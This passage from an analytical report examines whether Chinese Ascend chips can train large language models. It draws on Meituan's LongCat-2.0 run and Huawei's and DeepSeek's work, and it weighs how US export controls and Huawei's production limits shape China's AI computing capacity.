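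The paper concludes that Ascend can handle every stage of training a leading language model, and describes the result as comparable to DeepSeek-R1. Huawei had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also knew the chips better than any customer could, so its success in 2025 doesn't contradict DeepSeek's failure that year. Together, the two accounts suggest that the hardware was adequate but the software was hard for anyone outside Huawei to use, even with Huawei engineers on site.

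### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's run is the better test because Meituan doesn't make chips. It announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026, less than four weeks after the Shenzhen announcement. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the weights, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion per token, and was pre-trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The model is almost exactly the size of V4-Pro, and its pre-training took slightly more computation. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026), which summarizes a report by the business magazine Caixin, calls the run a first for a model of this size.

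Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators to train LongCat-2.0 but didn't name their maker, as The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted. Some reports simply credit Huawei, including Udinmwen's *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (2026). Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0, but that support is for running the finished model and doesn't identify the chips that trained it.

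The technical details make it very likely that LongCat-2.0 was trained on Huawei chips. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Meituan made the run more stable partly by handling errors in HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between Ascend chips. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own technical post, describes supernodes of up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has 48 nodes.

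Not all sources agree that Meituan used the 910C. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) lists Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoDs among its topics, but the 48 machines fit the CloudMatrix384 better. It is also unclear whether Meituan's "cards" are chips or dies. If they are dies, the cluster had about 25,000 chips in some 65 supernodes, roughly fifty times as many chips as a Shenzhen cluster of 512. If they are chips, the cluster was twice that size.

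### How well Meituan's cluster ran

Meituan's figures are consistent with one another. 杨 gives a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens per day, so 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. According to Tabbit's summary, the run lasted more than a month. Fifty thousand cards running for 35 days come to about 1.75 million accelerator-days, close to the "millions" that Meituan reports. At a trillion tokens per day, the cluster would process 13 billion tokens in less than twenty minutes.

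The company has not published its MFU, saying only that tuning raised it "1.5倍", which can mean either to 1.5 times the original figure or by 1.5 times that figure. But MFU can be estimated from the daily total of a trillion tokens, which is about 231 tokens per second for each card. By the usual formula, that is 67 trillion useful operations per second, or 18 to 19% of peak for a 910C die. If the cards were full chips, it would be about 9%.

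The same formula gives a utilization of about 24 to 25% for the 27-second step in Shenzhen, so chip utilization was probably higher on the smaller cluster. Some decline in utilization is normal at Meituan's scale. If the cards were dies, Meituan's figure is close to the 18 to 21% that the Beam developers reported for real pre-training on Nvidia's B300.

Meituan also describes its fault handling, which a short run doesn't test. Its software detected broken parts, routed traffic around them and recovered automatically, and the cluster could continue with fewer cards. These measures cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70%, though Meituan doesn't give the rate itself. To catch silent errors, it checked for flipped bits in the chips, used operations that always give the same result for the same input, and compared outputs bit by bit. It also used the Muon optimizer at full scale and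 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in texts a million tokens long, with single texts split more than 512 ways.

The company reports no rollbacks, meaning it never had to return to an earlier version of the weights and discard the training done since then. It also reports no "irrecoverable" loss spikes, so there may have been spikes that went away on their own.

Like Huawei, Meituan fitted the model to the hardware. It based its sparse attention on DeepSeek's but changed how the model selects earlier tokens, so that the chips read longer continuous stretches of memory. Scattered reads were the main reason backward attention was so slow on the Shenzhen cluster.

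The finished model is good, though not the best of its time. In Meituan's comparison, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9%, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone can test the model, because Meituan released the weights in July under the MIT license. But the weights don't record which chips were used to train them, so the claim about hardware still depends on Meituan's own account.

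### What this means for the three readings

The Shenzhen government concluded in June that Chinese chips can support the training of world-class models. This is probably true, but its own run was weak evidence for it. Huawei's 2025 paper was better evidence, and LongCat-2.0, released later that June, was much better. Those who accepted the Shenzhen result but considered it narrow were right, but LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence against those who also doubted that Ascend chips could pre-train a large model.

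Tom's Hardware's complaint about missing evidence applies to Meituan too, since nobody outside the company has confirmed the chips, the failure rate or the speed. Still, Meituan has disclosed more than the Shenzhen government did in June, and a made-up account would be unlikely to match the layout of Huawei's supernodes so closely. The R2 episode also matters less than it did in 2025. It is still good evidence that a skilled team could fail on these chips at that time, but not that the chips could not do the work.

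Unlike Huawei and Meituan, which designed their models around the hardware, the Shenzhen team took a model that another company had developed largely with Nvidia's tools and got it to train at a respectable speed on Ascend without changing its architecture. A developer who wanted to pre-train a model of V4's design on these chips could build on that work, provided the team releases its kernels.

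## What the result means for US export controls

US export controls cover finished AI chips as well as the machines and memory China needs to make its own. The Shenzhen run is evidence of how well Chinese chips can work, but much of the argument over the controls is about how many chips China can make.

### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's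 H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is within both limits. Officials start from a presumption of denial for anything stronger, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. The B300, for example, has a TPP of about 54,000.

By the same measure, the 910C scores about 12,000. On paper, then, the United States is willing to sell China a better chip than the one the Shenzhen team used, but under strict conditions. An exporter can send China at most half as many chips as it ships to US customers. It must also have an independent US laboratory test the chips and show that exporting them won't make US customers wait longer. In November, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, after selling $2.4 billion of them in its latest quarter.

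Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply a Chinese company's foreign branches. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to chips in third countries. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

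The main recent rule on chipmaking is BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. It also extended US jurisdiction to more goods made abroad, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Under the controls, a logic chip is advanced if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer-class process or finer (Holland & Knight, 2024). Every recent Ascend chip meets that definition.

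The most important tools are lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and the Dutch company ASML makes the best ones. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* reports that the Netherlands bars ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and restricts some of the more advanced models from the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, that bill in the US Congress would ban sales of any immersion DUV machine to China, even for making older kinds of chip. In late November, 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported a plan to attach the bill to the annual defense act. The bill was still not law at the start of December, when five EU countries backed the Dutch government's objections, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S.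 chip export control bill* (2026).

### The argument that the controls helped Huawei

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy chips they would otherwise have ignored, and to write software for them. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls have made limited progress toward their goals but have clearly accelerated China's long-standing drive for self-reliance. According to 凤凰网, ASML similarly says that cutting China off from chipmaking equipment would speed up the development of Chinese machines, though ASML earns about 20% of its revenue in China and has an interest in saying so.

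Uncertainty about supply may matter as much as an outright ban. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* argues that the controls delay a Chinese system of chips and software but also make one inevitable, and that the January licensing policy didn't make supply predictable again. Ten months later, Nvidia decided to stop shipping, and a Chinese developer that had planned its next cluster around the H200 would have had to start again. Chinese experts cited in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, likewise predicted that further US pressure on Nvidia could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

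Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, at least 60% more than the year before, based on orders already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. All three are large enough to write their own software for a new chip. The same article, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia's sales in China had "dropped to zero".

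The Shenzhen run, in which engineers spent a month on Ascend software, fits this account, but it is weak evidence that the controls caused the effort. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* notes that the Chinese government has given self-sufficiency in chips top priority for many years, so a city government might well have backed such a project even without the controls. The big companies' orders are better evidence, because private firms had long preferred Nvidia.

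Supporters of the controls reply that a working alternative is of limited use if China can't make enough of it. In December 2025, after the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. David Feith made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith (2026) cited estimates by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, compared with US production of about 6.89 million. He added that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described a shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint.

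### How many chips Huawei can make

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will produce about 5.9 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 805,000 in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

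Epoch AI built up its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | up to 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | up to 4 TB/s |

Fewer than a sixth of these chips, 240,000, would have Chinese HBM. In 2025 Huawei was planning to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI's lower figure of 430,000 is how many chips Huawei's remaining foreign memory could support.

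The $12 billion revenue forecast is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Spread over 1.5 million chips, it comes to $8,000 per chip, 40% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either most Ascend chips sell for much less than $20,000, or the forecast was based on fewer chips.

Memory limits Huawei more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A 950 chip has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and a standard wafer fits roughly 140 such dies. Even if only a third of the dies worked, the year's 1.07 million 950s would need about 46,000 wafers, less than one month of that capacity. SMIC has other customers, and not all of its advanced lines can make this die, but there is still plenty of capacity to expand die production.

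SMIC's manufacturing is still slow and wasteful. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from first wafer step to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. SMIC also gets far fewer working dies from each wafer. Without EUV machines, it can't make its circuits much finer, and Epoch AI expects it to have only about half of TSMC's transistor density through 2030. The lower density limits the speed of each chip more than the number of chips SMIC can make.

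Both sides of the debate tend to overlook who made the 910C's parts. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies made by TSMC and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. The Decoder reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. The chips in the Shenzhen cluster may therefore have been designed in China but mostly made abroad. If so, the run is evidence of what Huawei's designers and programmers can do, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can do. It would also have depended on a gap in enforcement that BIS has been trying to close. The November rule leaves foreign manufacturers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

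Critics reply that the gap in memory will shrink. Epoch AI agrees, and expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives about 100, so in 2028 Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it got from Chinese factories that year, it would reach about 11%.

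China doesn't need to match Nvidia's output to train good models. LongCat-2.0 took more than 50,000 accelerators, which is only about 6% of the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025, even if each accelerator was a full chip. An older CSIS analysis, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, favors the controls but says they can at best slow and disrupt Huawei and SMIC. On the estimates above, they are doing that. The chip shortage doesn't prevent a well-funded company from pre-training a large model, but it limits how many large training runs Chinese companies can do, how many experiments they can try first, and how many users they can serve afterward.

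### The Ascend 950 and DeepSeek's software

Unlike the 910C, Huawei's successor 950 series can calculate directly in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats of V4's weights, but it is probably slower in BF16. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, about half that of an H100. If it runs BF16 at half its FP8 rate, as is usual, it would reach about 500 TFLOPS, compared with about 750 for the 910C. Huawei made the 950's logic dies 40% smaller than the 910C's, probably because small dies are easier to make without defects.

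The 950PR, which makes up half of the expected output, has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing users' prompts, which requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic. Memory bandwidth often limited the training of V4-Pro in Shenzhen, so a 950PR running the team's BF16 software would probably do that job more slowly than a 910C. The 950DT has faster memory and should suit training better, but Huawei didn't plan to release it until the last quarter of 2026.

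Shan and Patel tested a 950PR in October. In one test they ran up to 64 copies of a program in which each memory read supplies the address for the next, so the reads can't overlap. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with 18 copies, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores and that the extra copies had to wait for a free core. Timing differences between cores also showed which of the chip's two dies each core was on. These tests help programmers by showing how Huawei built the chip, but they don't measure how fast it trains a model.

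The 950's variants differ in the number of cores and the size of the memory and cache, and some may exist only for testing. Shan and Patel explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so the company sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. This sorting lets Huawei sell parts it would otherwise throw away, and is further evidence that manufacturing is the weak point.

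The software has improved faster. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools and libraries:

- TileLang, a language for writing kernels
- DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication
- DeepEP, for sending tokens between experts
- FlashMLA, for attention
- TileKernels and DeepSelect, two further kernel libraries

The Shenzhen team had to write or tune much of this kind of code itself a few months earlier. A team starting now could begin with DeepSeek's versions, but for training it would also need fast backward-pass kernels, which were the slowest kernels in the Shenzhen team's work.

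At the start of December, DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. The short wait is largely due to caching, because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input in earlier requests. Without a cache, the system would have had to process roughly 350,000 input tokens per second for a single user to match that wait. Still, the service handles substantial commercial traffic, which is a harder test of reliability than a demonstration.

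Shan and Patel think DeepSeek is helping Huawei prove its chips in exchange for computing power it can't otherwise buy. They call Huawei's software ecosystem already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The first Ascend recipe for V4-Pro, with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11.67%, supported Epoch AI's view in the spring, but DeepSeek's releases since then have weakened the case for it.

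Better software is the strongest argument against the controls, since BIS can't stop Chinese engineers from writing it and everyone with an Ascend chip can use it. For the Shenzhen team, almost tripling the MFU had the same effect as almost tripling the number of chips. But such gains can't continue for long, because a chip that already runs at 34% of its peak can at most triple its speed again. Even that wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia, whose output of computing power is about 25 times Huawei's before accounting for differences in software.

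### DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the matter. The chips would make up only part of the site, which DeepSeek expects to draw about a gigawatt of power. As of September, the cluster was still a plan, and its schedule depended on how many chips Huawei could produce.

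The cluster's 160,000 chips would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, an amount Nvidia ships in little more than a day. The plan is good evidence for both arguments, because a leading Chinese developer is prepared to depend on Huawei for a major data center, and that single order would use up much of the supply of Huawei's best chip.

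DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and had no plans at the time to train on them. This fits its reported return to Nvidia hardware after the trouble with R2, and it suggests that DeepSeek had not changed its mind about training by September, despite the Shenzhen result. Using the chips for inference may also make sense while chips are scarce. If Ascend chips compare better with Nvidia's in inference than in training, a company with both should use the Ascend chips to serve its customers.

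### Retraining a public model on a thousand chips

The chip shortage hardly affects work on the scale of the Shenzhen run. At 1.5 million chips a year, Huawei makes a thousand in about six hours. If the team had only 512, as its own profile suggests, Huawei could make them in about three hours. A university, a provincial government or a mid-sized company could obtain such a cluster even if Huawei's output stayed at a few percent of Nvidia's.

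The Shenzhen team needed so few chips because it started from the public weights of a near-frontier model. Its run is the first published example that other outside teams can follow if they want to change all of those weights on Chinese hardware, though the team had Huawei's help.

Export controls can still affect which models are available to retrain. If a shortage of chips delays DeepSeek's next pre-training run, everyone who builds on its models has to wait too. But once a company publishes a model's weights, limits on chips do little to control what others build from them.

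Limits based on training computation have a similar weakness. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, controlled exports of weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. By the usual formula, V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, and the June run added between 4 × 10²¹ and 10²², at most about 0.1%. A rule that counted only the original training would treat the two versions as identical, and counting the later training too would barely change the total.

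Such a rule would have missed little in the case of the Shenzhen model, because the training mainly improved its scores on one kind of problem. Other post-training, such as reinforcement learning, can do more with a similarly small amount of computation, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much retraining improves a model. The question is now hypothetical for US exports, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed the control on model weights.

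The new rule on rented chips wouldn't prevent such a run either. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or a thousand 910Cs. A foreign data center can therefore stay just below the limit and still offer Chinese customers as much computing power as the Shenzhen team had. BIS could lower the threshold, but a Chinese team could still do the work on Huawei chips at home.
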